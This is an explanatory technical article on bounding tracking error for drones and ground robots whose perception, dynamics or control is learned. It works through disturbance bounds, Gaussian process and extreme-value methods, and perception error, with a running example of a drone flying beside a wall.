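# Probabilistic Error Bounds for Learned Vehicle Controllers under Perception Uncertainty and Disturbances

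## Tracking error and the learned parts of a vehicle's control loop

A drone, aircraft or self-driving car usually follows a reference trajectory, a planned path that specifies when the vehicle should reach each point. No vehicle follows it exactly, because wind or rough ground pushes the vehicle aside and imperfect sensors lead it to correct towards slightly the wrong place. The tracking error is the distance between where the vehicle is and where it should be on the reference trajectory at that moment. Anyone sending a vehicle past a wall or between two trees needs to know how large this error can become.

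Civil aviation has long worked with limits of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 2. Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* defines the navigation standard RNAV 1, which requires an aircraft to keep its total system error within 1 nautical mile for 95% of the flight time. Air routes are wide enough for errors of that size, but a drone inspecting a building needs a comparable limit in centimetres. Its steering may also depend on neural networks, whose errors are not listed on a data sheet. The subject here is how to find, without such figures, a distance and a probability that the vehicle stays within it.

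### Once round the loop

A vehicle's control loop repeats many times a second. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, uses a typical loop. A program called an estimator merges sensor readings into a state estimate, which consists of the drone's position, velocity and tilt. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the remaining steps. A position controller multiplies the difference between the planned and estimated positions by a fixed gain to get a velocity command. Further controllers turn that command into an acceleration, the acceleration into thrust and tilt, and the tilt into a rate of rotation that the motors can produce. The drone moves, and the sensors take new readings for the next pass through the loop.

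Errors enter the control loop at two points, one of which is the sensors. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Al Tasim and Sun (2026) simulated a 2.6 kg drone with a standard set of instruments. They gave its satellite receiver 0.7 m of position noise and its barometric altimeter 0.8 m of height noise, plus a slowly drifting offset. An estimator can average out much of the noise, but the drift is harder to remove because for a while it looks just like real motion.

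The other point is between the command and the motion, where the disturbance acts. A disturbance is any effect on the motion that the controller's model does not predict, whether from a gust, a patch of gravel, or an error in the model itself. Al Tasim and Sun modeled wind as a steady mean plus turbulence. Its force grows as the square of the wind speed relative to the drone, so a 12 m/s wind pushes a hovering drone sixteen times as hard as a 3 m/s wind. Their conventional controller had no information about the wind and could react only after the drone had drifted. It failed completely in mean winds of 13 to 15 m/s.

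### Two errors and a tube

Write $x$ for the true state of the vehicle, $x^*$ for the state that the reference trajectory prescribes at that moment, and $\hat{x}$ for the vehicle's own estimate. The tracking error is the size of $x - x^*$. The estimation error is the size of $\hat{x} - x$, the distance between where the vehicle is and where its estimate places it. The controller has access to neither. It works on the perceived error, which mixes them:

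$$\hat{x} - x^* = (x - x^*) + (\hat{x} - x)$$

If the position estimate is stuck 10 cm too far to the left, a perfect controller will drive the perceived error to zero, and the vehicle will travel 10 cm to the right of its path for as long as the fault lasts, while the onboard log shows zero tracking error. A higher gain only makes the vehicle reach this offset sooner. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which vehicles have fewer independent controls than directions of motion. The perceived error then settles in a ring whose inner edge depends on the estimation error and whose outer edge depends on both the estimation error and the disturbance.

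If an engineer can show that the tracking error stays below some radius $r$, the vehicle stays inside a ball of that radius around the moving reference point, and the ball traces out a tube along the trajectory. In the systems that *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) treats, the difference between actual and reference state evolves in the same way whatever the reference is, so the engineer can learn one tube from samples and use it around any planned trajectory. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) computes a tube that widens where its model of the vehicle is poor. When the state estimate is also uncertain, a second tube can bound the estimation error. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) computes both tubes.

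### Where learning can sit

Engineers have put neural networks at every stage of the loop, and each position leaves a different thing unknown.

The perception module turns images into an estimate of part of the state. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. A network on the drone marks which pixels of the camera image belong to a racing gate, and conventional software calculates the drone's position from those pixels, the known size and place of the gates, and a model of the drone's motion. Chou and colleagues instead use a network to infer position and heading directly from an image of 48 by 48 pixels. With either method, nobody knows in advance how wrong the estimate will be for a view unlike those in the training data. Simulation is a weak guide to this error. In 100 simulated flights for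 each of their controllers, Bahnam and colleagues found that lap times closely matched the real ones, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not reproduce the vision errors that occasionally brought down the real drone.

Learning can also supply the dynamics model, which predicts how the vehicle will move in response to a command. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes networks that learn only the difference between a physics model and measured flight, which made autonomous landings more accurate. It also covers Neural-Fly, which adapts to the wind during flight and keeps a drone stable in winds above 12 m/s. The error that remains after learning is unknown and varies with flight conditions. Knuth and colleagues point out that planning makes this error worse, since a planner may choose a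 route that looks good only because the model is wrong there.

If the control law is learned, its corrections may not reduce the tracking error. MonoRace has a second network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that takes the estimated state and sets the motor commands 500 times a second. It replaces the whole chain of position, velocity and tilt controllers. For a hand-written law like the one in PX4's position loop, an engineer can read the speed of correction off the gain. The usual measure of this speed is the contraction rate, the exponential rate at which the controller shrinks the tracking error when nothing disturbs it. A network has no single parameter that gives this rate. Engineers have to establish that the network shrinks the error at all, and for every state the vehicle may reach, even though they can test only some of those states.

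At the extreme, one network can handle nearly the whole control loop. *SkyDreamer* (2025) maps gate masks, extracted from onboard images, to motor commands in one learned step, and has flown real loops on the same type of racing drone. Tracking error is hardest to bound in this case. If the motor commands do not depend on an explicit position estimate, an engineer can no longer use the error of such an estimate to predict how far the drone will stray. An observer can still record where the drone flew, but has no simple way to divide a deviation into a part due to vision and a part due to wind. A racing network may not even have a timed path to deviate from. Methods that bound perception error and wind separately and then add up their effects need an interface between perception and control, so they are better suited to vehicles with some learned components than to vehicles controlled by a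 single network.

### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

A worst-case bound guarantees that the tracking error never exceeds $r$ if the disturbance never exceeds a known limit. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) obtains such a bound by treating the flight as a pursuit, in which a realistic model of the vehicle chases the simplified model used by the planner. The bound is the largest distance that can open up between them when the pursuer responds optimally to the worst-case evader and the worst-case wind within the limit. It is computed before the vehicle moves and does not require a map of the obstacles.

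In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show that a learned control law can have a bound of the same type. They train the controller together with a second network, which computes a number $V$ from the tracking error. $V$ is zero when there is no error and grows without limit as the error grows. They must establish that $V$ falls whenever it is at or above 1, for every planned motion and every disturbance within the limits. An error that starts where $V$ is at most 1 then stays in that region, because leaving would require $V$ to rise past 1, and $V$ is falling when it equals 1. After each round of training, a solver searches for a combination of error, plan and disturbance that breaks the condition. They add any it finds to the training data and stop when it finds none, to within its numerical precision.

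These guarantees hold only while the disturbance stays within an assumed limit. Li and colleagues assume that wind adds at most 0.1 m/s of drift in each direction to their simulated drone, so their bound guarantees nothing in a wind that adds 0.2 m/s. A designer can raise the limit, but wind has no natural maximum at which to set it, and a limit that covers the strongest recorded gust makes the tube too wide to fly in. Both analyses also assume that the controller receives the true tracking error, so they don't account for errors in the state estimate.

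Learned components bring a more basic difficulty. As Knuth and colleagues argue, an engineer who does not know the true dynamics can only make a finite number of trial runs, so any claim about the largest error is an inference from a sample. Such an inference comes with a confidence level whether or not anyone states it. A probabilistic bound states it:

$$P\big(\text{tracking error} \le r \ \text{throughout the flight}\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

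Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failure, for instance 0.01. The bound above applies throughout a flight, whereas the 95% in RNAV 1 is a share of flight time across a whole population of aircraft. An aircraft that strayed for three minutes of every hour would therefore be within RNAV 1's 95% but would violate the bound on every flight of an hour or more.

In practice the two kinds of bound are used together. Knuth and colleagues first estimate a limit on the disturbance from data, with 99% confidence, and then do an ordinary worst-case analysis, which assumes the disturbance could take the worst value within that limit at every instant. Because only the first step is probabilistic, they don't need to know the full distribution of the noise. However, the tube is wider than it needs to be most of the time, since real disturbances rarely act at full strength in the worst direction for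 a whole flight. Both Knuth and colleagues and Chou and colleagues name this as a weakness of their methods.

### What a planner does with the bound

To use the bound, a planner, the program that chooses the reference trajectory, enlarges every obstacle by the radius of the tube and looks for a path around the enlarged obstacles. Such a path is safe for as long as the bound holds. Designers have always added some safety margin, and Chen and colleagues object that a margin picked by feel guarantees nothing.

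Leaving out the margin can cause collisions. Knuth and colleagues drove a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot among three barrels. It hit a barrel in 6 of 15 runs when the planner checked only the reference trajectory for collisions, and in none of 24 when the planner checked the whole tube. A tube that omits one source of error can fail just as badly. In simulation, Chou and colleagues gave one planner tubes that assumed perfect knowledge of the state. The vehicle left its tube in 60 of 150 trials with a car and 142 of 150 with a drone, but never did so with the planner that allowed for estimation error. The missing error term did not directly cause all of these failures. In the drone crash that the paper illustrates for this planner, the plan also went beyond the positions covered by the training images, where the perception module was much worse.

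An error bound that is too wide rules out safe routes, because a gap between two obstacles is passable only if it is wider than twice the tube's radius. Knuth and colleagues applied an earlier method, designed for noise-free data, to their noisy recordings, and it returned an infinite error bound, which made every plan infeasible. Their own method had a milder and more useful effect. The tube grew too large over a patch of artificial rough ground in the Jackal's test area, so the planner found no routes across it.

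### A drone beside a wall

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a drone flies along a straight line parallel to a wall. When it is exactly on the line, its nearest part is 0.8 m from the wall. Satellite positioning with 0.7 m of noise would be too imprecise, so the drone uses a camera and a learned perception module to estimate its sideways position.

Let $y$ be the drone's displacement from the line in metres, positive towards the wall, so that its absolute value is the tracking error and contact occurs at $y = 0.8$. The drone starts on the line. Its controller has the same form as PX4's position loop: it multiplies the perceived error by a gain $k$ of 2 per second and commands that velocity back towards the line. A perceived error of 0.1 m produces a correction of 0.2 m/s. To keep the arithmetic short, the drone takes up the commanded velocity at once, whereas a real one needs a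 moment to tilt and accelerate. The motion is then

$$\dot{y} = -2\,(y + e) + w$$

where $\dot{y}$ is the sideways velocity, $e$ is the error in the position estimate and $w$ is the drift that the wind adds. With $e$ and $w$ both zero, the displacement halves about every 0.35 seconds.

The position estimate is wrong by at most 0.15 m, and the wind adds at most 0.3 m/s of drift. This drift is the sideways motion left over after the drone has leaned into the wind, so the wind itself may be much faster. Each limit holds throughout a flight with probability 99%. The two errors can combine dangerously when a gust blows towards the wall while the camera places the drone farther from the wall than it is, because the controller then steers the drone even closer.

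A steady drift of 0.3 m/s would carry the drone to the wall in under three seconds if the controller were off. With the controller on, ruling out contact depends on how the loop combines the two errors and on whether anyone can justify the figures of 0.3 m/s and 0.15 m.

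## Bounding the disturbance from wind and model error

No instrument on the drone beside the wall measures the sideways drift that the example limits to 0.3 m/s. An engineer has to work the disturbance out by subtraction. Write $\dot{x}$ for the rate at which the vehicle's state actually changes and $\hat{h}(x,u)$ for the rate that the model predicts in state $x$ under command $u$. The disturbance is the gap between them:

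$$d = \dot{x} - \hat{h}(x,u)$$

If the controller commands 0.20 m/s away from the wall and the drone moves away at only 0.05 m/s, the disturbance is 0.15 m/s towards the wall. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (Colombo, Beckers and Giribet, 2026) describes the same subtraction for forces, where whatever the model accounts for is subtracted from the measured acceleration. The acceleration comes from an inertial sensor or from differentiating a velocity estimate. Both are noisy, so each recorded difference, or residual, contains measurement noise as well as the real disturbance.

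The disturbance $d$ combines several unrelated causes. A steady wind applies roughly the same force for minutes, so a controller can estimate it and compensate, but a gust may end before the estimate settles. Rough ground stays in place, so a robot that slips on a patch of gravel will probably slip there again. A learned model's errors also repeat, but they depend on the state and the command. For example, a network that underpredicts drag at high speed does so on every fast leg. An engineer can therefore learn a lot about the ground and the model from repeated runs, but much less about the next gust.

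Tilt errors may contribute more to the disturbance than wind. *Trajectory Tracking Control Design for Autonomous Helicopters with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (Schitz, Dauer and Mercorelli, 2026) first removes the drag due to the estimated mean wind, then bounds the remaining disturbance by 2.5 m/s². Only 0.5 m/s² of this covers gusts and other unmodeled effects. The rest allows for the helicopter tilting up to 7° away from its commanded attitude, which points its thrust in slightly the wrong direction. At a thrust per unit mass of 16 m/s², a 7° error changes the acceleration by nearly 2 m/s².

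### A single limit fixed in advance

The simplest bound is a constant taken from weather records, design data or earlier flights. Li and colleagues assume a drift of at most 0.1 m/s in each direction, at every position and speed. Schitz and colleagues suggest estimating their limits from flight tests or simulations and then monitoring them in flight. A constant has the advantage of being easy to monitor.

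The disturbance limit is also crude, because a value large enough for the worst state is applied everywhere. Schitz and colleagues simulated a small research helicopter accelerating into a 30 m circle at 15 m/s, in a mean wind of 7 m/s. Depending on the controller, the tracking errors filled only 38 to 51% of the region the analysis had certified. Some of that slack comes from the later step that turns a disturbance limit into a region, and they acknowledge that a single maneuver is limited evidence.

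A constant bound is especially loose when the disturbance depends on the command. In *Safe and Performant Control via Efficient Overapproximation of the Reachable Set*, Cao and Coogan simulate a car on a road of unknown friction, where the car loses between 10 and 60% of the commanded acceleration. It can lose up to 6 m/s² from a command of 10 m/s², but only 0.6 m/s² from a command of 1 m/s². A constant bound that covers both commands would have to be at least 6 m/s², which is six times the smaller command.

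Choosing a smaller range can improve performance but also make collisions more likely. Cao and Coogan computed commands for a 1.5-second drive to a goal next to an obstacle, then simulated each set of commands 1,000 times. With a friction range that always contained the true value, the car reached the goal in 580 runs and never hit the obstacle. With a range that contained the true value a quarter of the time, it reached the goal in 719 runs but hit the obstacle in 256. Weighing four nested ranges together gave 651 successes and no collisions. However, they knew the exact distribution of the friction, which nobody knows for a real road.

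### Gaussian processes

A bound can instead vary with the state, so that it is tight where the engineer has good data and loose elsewhere. A Gaussian process is a common way to get one. It predicts the disturbance at a new state from the residuals at similar recorded states. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that sets how closely the disturbances at two states should resemble each other, usually less and less as the states move apart. Let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the recorded residuals, $K$ the kernel values between all pairs of recorded states, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the kernel values between the new state and the recorded ones, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise. The prediction has a mean and a variance:

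$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the residuals. The variance starts at $k(x,x)$, the engineer's uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second term reduces it near recorded states. Far from those states, the second term vanishes and the variance returns to $k(x,x)$.

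The interval is then $\mu(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence. *Safe Learning-based Tracking Control for Quadrotors under Wind Disturbances* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses such an interval for the wind force on a simulated drone, with 95.5% confidence for $\beta = 2$ and 99.7% for $\beta = 3$. These percentages are those of the normal distribution and apply to one state picked in advance, but a flight passes through many states. If the errors at 100 states were independent and each interval held with probability 99%, all 100 would hold with probability 37%. Errors at neighboring states are related, so the real probability is higher, but it can still be well short of 99%.

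A uniform error bound covers all the states in a region at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies inside the interval everywhere in the region. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, derive one in two steps. They lay a grid of $M$ points over the region and share the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them, which requires

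$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)}$$

They then extend the bound to states between grid points. The true function and the prediction can change only a limited amount over a short distance, so a small extra term that shrinks with the grid spacing covers the added error. A finer grid increases $M$, but this loosens the bound only slightly because $M$ appears inside a logarithm.

Suppose the drone's drift beside the wall depends only on how far along the wall it has flown, and at the windiest spot the Gaussian process gives a mean of 0.12 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.06 m/s. Three standard deviations above the mean is 0.30 m/s. For a uniform bound with 101 grid points and $\delta = 0.01$, $\beta$ rises to 4.3 and the limit to 0.38 m/s, before adding the extra term. To get back to 0.30 m/s, the engineer needs enough further flights to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.04 m/s. If the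 drift depended on six quantities, each with 101 grid points, the full grid would have about a trillion points and $\beta$ would be 8.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Lederer and colleagues assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the engineer's chosen Gaussian process. The main alternative treats the function as fixed and assumes a known limit on its norm, a measure of its roughness relative to the kernel. This limit is hard to calculate, and practitioners have often replaced the resulting multiplier with a constant of their own choosing, according to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025). The review recommends the fixed-function approach where a control system needs a robust guarantee, although its constants are the hardest to obtain. Guessing them can invalidate the guarantee. *Safety in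 safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) illustrates how a set of supposedly safe choices can include unsafe ones when the interval used to construct it is invalid.

Recent work has made these bounds more usable. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends them to other kinds of noise and compares a new bound with two older ones on a safe-control task, where the choice of bound changed how often the controller succeeded. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full calculation, which slows sharply as recordings accumulate, with a linear regression on a fixed set of wave-like functions, and aims to keep a uniform bound.

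The interval bounds the underlying function, which is roughly the average disturbance in each state, and the calculation treats wind gusts as noise around that average. More data narrows the interval but doesn't weaken the gusts. After a thousand passes along the wall, the engineer may know the average drift at each point to within a centimetre per second, but the next gust can still add 0.2 m/s. A limit on the disturbance therefore needs a separate allowance for gusts.

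### A network that lies above the residuals

Knuth and colleagues bound the average and the scatter together. They train one network or linear model to predict the motion and a second network, $w(x,u)$, to predict how large the residual can get for a given state and command. The aim is

$$|d| \le w(x,u)$$

separately for each component of the state. They train $w$ with a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero whenever $w$ lies at or above the residual and grows with the shortfall when it lies below. Ordinary training would place the network in the middle of the residuals, whereas a hinge loss pushes it towards their upper edge. Any sufficiently large $w$ would satisfy a hinge loss, so a useful bound also has to stay low where the residuals are small.

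Training does not guarantee the inequality, even on the recorded data. Knuth and colleagues therefore look at the amount by which the residual exceeds the network's output:

$$Z = \max_k \big(|d_k| - w_k(x,u)\big)$$

where $k$ runs over the components. If $Z$ never rises above zero, the network is a valid bound as it stands. Otherwise it needs a constant buffer $\phi$, at least as large as the largest value $Z$ can take. The engineer has only a finite sample of $Z$ from recordings kept out of training, and the largest value in a sample usually falls short of the largest value possible.

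Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, supplies the missing step. The engineer divides the sample into batches of equal size and keeps only the largest $Z$ in each. A classical theorem states that, as batches grow, the distribution of suitably scaled maxima can approach only one family of curves, whatever the distribution of the individual values, provided that it settles down at all. This family, the generalized extreme value distribution, has a location $m$, a scale $s$ and a shape $\xi$:

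$$G(z) = \exp\!\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{z-m}{s}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

$G(z)$ is the probability that a batch maximum is at most $z$. The engineer fits $m$, $s$ and $\xi$ to the batch maxima. If $\xi$ is zero or positive, the fitted distribution has no upper limit, so no finite buffer is enough. If $\xi$ is negative, the distribution's upper limit, $m - s/\xi$, is the estimated maximum of $Z$. Knuth and colleagues choose a value that exceeds the maximum with 99% confidence and use it as $\phi$.

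They also check the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. The test measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed distribution of batch maxima, and a wide gap means that the end point should not be trusted. Passing is weaker evidence, because even a poor curve can pass when there are few batches, and because the end point lies beyond the observed maxima, where there are no data to compare with the curve.

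For the drone beside the wall, suppose the engineer has 10,000 samples of $Z$ in 100 batches, and the fit gives a location of 0.010 m/s, a scale of 0.006 m/s and a shape of −0.3. The end point is then $0.010 + 0.006/0.3 = 0.030$ m/s. The engineer sets the buffer at 0.04 m/s to allow for uncertainty in the fit. If $w$ stays at or below 0.26 m/s along the planned flight, adding the buffer gives the 0.30 m/s used in the example.

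The resulting bound, $|d| \le w(x,u) + \phi$, applies to every state and command in the trusted domain, the region close to the collected data. For one of their drones, Knuth and colleagues built this domain from balls around the training points, choosing the radius so that 90% of the held-out recordings fell inside at least one ball. The bound gives no guarantee outside the domain, where there is no data to support the network or the fitted maximum. The theory also requires independent samples. Successive readings from one flight are far from independent, so Knuth and colleagues thinned the recordings before fitting.

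### Why slopes fail on noisy data

The earlier method that returned infinite bounds on these recordings also used extreme value theory, but to estimate a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the model's error can change from one state to another. If that constant is $L$ and the error at a recorded state is $e$, then the error at a distance $r$ from that state is at most $e + Lr$. The method estimated $L$ from the slopes between pairs of recordings.

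Noise makes these slopes meaningless at short distances. Suppose two residuals differ by 0.02 m/s purely because of noise. If the drone recorded them 10 cm apart, the slope between them is 0.2 m/s per metre. At 1 mm apart it is 20 m/s per metre, and it grows without limit as the separation approaches zero. Collecting more data does not help, because it produces more close pairs. Knuth and colleagues found positive shape parameters, from 0.16 to 0.62, on all three of their vehicles. The residual itself avoids this problem because it is not divided by a distance. If the noise is bounded, as Knuth and colleagues assume, the residual has a finite maximum.

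### Trials on a drone and a wheeled robot

Knuth and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone, a small Crazyflie drone and the Clearpath Jackal. They compared it with a naïve planner that ignored the tube and the trusted domain. The errors below are averages over each run, with the worst run in brackets. They measure distance in the whole state, which includes speeds or angles as well as position, so they are not strictly in metres.

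| Vehicle | Plans and runs of each | Buffer $\phi$ | Error with the full method | Error with the naïve planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 20 × 5 | 0.0075 | 0.021 (0.052) | 5,470 (248,000) |
| Crazyflie | 20 × 3 | 0.0178 | 0.066 (0.121) | 0.198 (0.294) |
| Jackal | 8 × 3 | 0.0002 | 0.193 (0.256) | 0.512 (1.514) |

The vehicles stayed inside their tubes in every run of the full method. The Crazyflie's model was a linear fit to 5,700 recordings, so the network $w$, with five layers of 1,024 neurons, had to account for everything the linear model left out. The naïve planner's errors on this drone understate how far it would have strayed, because a safety rule stopped any flight in which the drone was more than 0.2 m from the plan in any direction, and it stopped all of the naïve planner's flights.

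The Jackal runs without a tube help separate the benefit of the tube from that of staying close to the data. Tracking errors in these runs were similar to those of the full method, but the robot hit a barrel in 40% of them because its path left no room for ordinary errors. The naïve planner's errors were much larger, which suggests that staying close to the data limited the errors in the other runs.

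On the Jackal's rough ground, a variable bound also kept the planner away from terrain missing from the motion model's training data. Knuth and colleagues trained the motion model and the controller without any data from the rough patch, then trained $w$ on 11,000 recordings made with the patch in place. From these recordings, the bound network learned that the motion model's predictions are poor on the patch, which was enough for the planner to avoid it.

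The 24 runs without a failure are encouraging, but they are too few to confirm a figure like 99%. If the true failure rate were 12%, 24 independent runs would still all succeed about one time in twenty, and these runs may not be independent because they repeat only eight plans. The 99% confidence level for $\phi$ comes from the fitted distribution, and it is one of several that the final guarantee has to combine.

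### Sensing and canceling the wind

Much recent work tries to reduce the disturbance by estimating it in flight and canceling it, so that only the remainder needs a bound. In *WAND* (2026), a network infers the acceleration due to wind from a short history of a drone's own motion. Its training targets come from a simulator, which supplies the exact aerodynamic force. The flight policy takes the estimate as an input, and the estimate is also used directly to correct the commanded acceleration. In *GustPilot* (2026), a policy trained with one gate and one fan flew a 50 g drone through real courses with several gates and changing wind from fans. Kombo, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds*, keep the main model fixed and learn a small correction during flight. On a real miniature drone, in both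 uniform wind and a spatially varying wake, the correction improved prediction and tracking, and it helped more as the disturbance grew.

Colombo and colleagues compare compensating for the disturbance with the traditional remedy of raising the gain. In their simulation of a 1 kg drone under a severe disturbance, the position error after 20 seconds was 0.351 m with low gains and 0.134 m with the highest gains they tried, still above their target of 0.1 m. When a Gaussian process canceled the predicted force, the error with low gains fell to 0.028 m. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the Gaussian process received the scale of the disturbance as an input, which no real drone would have, and its training data came from the same two disturbance levels. Colombo and colleagues also chose the gain by trying values in simulation, although their theory would derive it from an error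 bound.

Such an improvement may come from knowing the wind, or the learned controller may simply be a better controller. Al Tasim and Sun set out to separate the two effects. Their estimator reads the last six seconds of a simulated drone's motion and commands and outputs the mean wind. Its typical error is 0.40 m/s when averaged over a flight and 1.05 m/s over a single six-second window. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, receives this estimate and adds a correction to the conventional controller's thrust and torques. Al Tasim and Sun then flew three versions through identical simulated wind, with 225 flights each.

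The conventional controller had a mean horizontal error of 1.32 m. The learned correction reduced this to 0.99 m with its wind inputs set to zero, and to 0.68 m with the wind estimate included, which is 48% below the conventional controller's error. Al Tasim and Sun attribute 48% of the improvement to perceiving the wind and 52% to better control in general. The share due to wind perception was 38% in a mean wind of 4 m/s, 66% at 8 m/s and 38% at 12 m/s. In climbing flights at 3 m/s, the estimate made horizontal tracking very slightly worse because an imperfect estimate of a negligible wind adds noise.

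This split depends on the baselines used. The version without wind information was the same network, trained to rely on a wind reading and then given a false reading of calm. A network trained without that input might have performed better, which would shrink the share due to wind perception. The conventional controller also had no integral term, a standard addition that accumulates past error to remove a steady offset without knowing the wind. The 48% would probably be smaller against a controller with one.

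After adding compensation, an engineer still has to record new residuals with the compensation running and bound those, because none of these improvements is itself a bound. An average error of 0.68 m, for example, doesn't limit the error of the next flight. The new residuals should be smaller, but they now include the estimator's mistakes. In Al Tasim and Sun's case they also include the gusts, because their estimator targets only the mean wind.

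### Calm air and storms

Even when calculated correctly, the limit applies only to the conditions in which the data were recorded. Suppose the engineer recorded all the data for the wall drone on days when the mean wind was at most 5 m/s. The batch maxima fit the curve, the shape parameter is negative, the test passes, and the limit is 0.30 m/s with 99% confidence. If the drone then flies in a 10 m/s wind, the force is four times as large as at 5 m/s, and the drift could reach 1.2 m/s if it grows in proportion to the force. More recordings from calm days would only increase the confidence in the 0.30 m/s limit for calm days.

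The bound $w(x,u)$ does not take the wind as an input. If a drone has the same position, speed and command in a breeze and in a gale, the network returns the same limit for both. A Gaussian process over the state has the same problem. In *Safe Trajectory Tracking for Underactuated Vehicles with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, Beckers, Colombo and Hirche restrict their bound to unknown forces that depend on the state and do not change with time. They suggest retraining on new data when the forces change slowly. That can work for a change of season or a worn propeller, but not for a gust, which lasts only seconds.

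Even for winds like those in the recordings, the sample may hold less information than its size suggests, because a thousand readings from one minute of flight may contain only a handful of gusts. Thinning the readings makes them more nearly independent, but it cannot add gusts that the drone never encountered. To learn about the largest gusts, an engineer has to fly on many different days.

An engineer also cannot safely extrapolate from light winds to strong ones. In Al Tasim and Sun's simulations, the conventional controller's mean error grew from 0.65 m at 4 m/s to 2.74 m at 12 m/s, and at 15 m/s its error in the worst flight was 47 m. The controller has a tilt limit, and once the wind force exceeds what that tilt can oppose, the drone blows away. The learned controller's worst error in winds of 13 to 15 m/s was 3.8 m, although it had trained only in winds up to 12 m/s. But the simulator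 capped the horizontal wind at 20 m/s, so the test did not cover stronger gusts.

One solution is to treat wind speed as part of the trusted domain. The bound then applies only up to the strongest wind in the recordings, and the drone needs a wind reading to check whether it is within that range. An onboard estimate with a typical error of about 1 m/s would be accurate enough if the operator leaves a margin. For example, if the recordings cover winds up to 5 m/s, the operator could ground the drone whenever the estimate exceeds 3 m/s. For the flight beside the wall, the limit of 0.3 m/s then holds with 99% confidence in mean winds of up to 5 m/s.

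## Bounding the error of learned perception

The perception error is the perception module's estimate minus the true value. For the drone beside the wall, the controller uses the camera's estimate directly, so the perception error is the term $e$, which the example limits to 0.15 m. Most vehicles' estimators also use other sensors, so perception error is only one source of their estimation error.

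Perception error is easier to measure than a disturbance. An engineer can fly the drone in a room with a motion-capture system, or render images from known positions, and compare each estimate with the true position. It is harder to bound the error for positions and lighting missing from the data.

### Sensor noise and learning error

Chou and colleagues split the perception error in two. Let $z_0$ be the clean image that a perfect camera would take in state $x$, $z$ the noisy image that the real camera takes, $p$ the network, and $Cx$ the part of the state that the network estimates. Then

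$$p(z) - Cx = \big(p(z) - p(z_0)\big) + \big(p(z_0) - Cx\big)$$

The left bracket is the effect of sensor noise. The right bracket is the learning error, the mistake that the network makes even on a clean image. To bound the effect of noise, the engineer needs the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. With $\epsilon(x)$ for the size of the learning error in state $x$,

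$$\|p(z) - Cx\| \le L\,\|z - z_0\| + \epsilon(x)$$

An image of 48 by 48 pixels has 2,304 brightness values. If noise changes each by 1% of full brightness, the whole image changes by 0.48 (the root of the summed squares). With $L$ at 0.04 m per unit, this noise shifts the drone's position estimate by at most about 0.02 m. This bound is loose for ordinary camera noise, because $L$ measures the network's response to the pattern of pixel changes it is most sensitive to, and random noise rarely resembles that pattern.

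$L$ cannot be determined by inspecting a large network, so Chou and colleagues estimate it from held-out images using extreme value theory, as Knuth and colleagues did to estimate the largest disturbance. The estimate exceeds the true $L$ with a chosen probability, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Engineers usually train a perception network to minimize its mean squared error over the training images. This average can be low even if the error is large in a few places, and the controller has to cope with that large error when the vehicle is in one of them.

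The wall in the example is 25 m long, and the engineer has images from all of it. The learning error is at most 0.07 m, and typically 0.03 m, except around a window at the 20 m mark. The glass there reflects the sky, and the error rises to 0.50 m along about 1.1 m of the wall. The average over the whole wall is only about 0.05 m, but a drone that hovers in front of the window to inspect it has an error of 0.50 m for the entire flight.

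*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an extreme example showing that no bound on the average perception error can guarantee stability by itself. The system in the example is unstable, so any deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. Its perception module works perfectly over an interval except at one point, where it returns zero, so the average error over the interval is exactly zero. A reference trajectory takes the system through that point. The wrong reading there sends the system out of the interval, where the module no longer works, and the deviation grows without limit. The example is artificial, since a real error is unlikely to be confined to one point and few trajectories would hit it.

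### Three bounds and one reflective window

A usable bound therefore has to cover every state that the vehicle might reach. Chou and colleagues offer three for the learning error. In simplified form they are

$$\bar\epsilon_1 = \max_{x \in D}\,\epsilon(x), \qquad \bar\epsilon_2 = \epsilon(x^*) + L_p\, r, \qquad \bar\epsilon_3 = \max_{x_i\ \text{near the tube}} \epsilon(x_i) + L_p R$$

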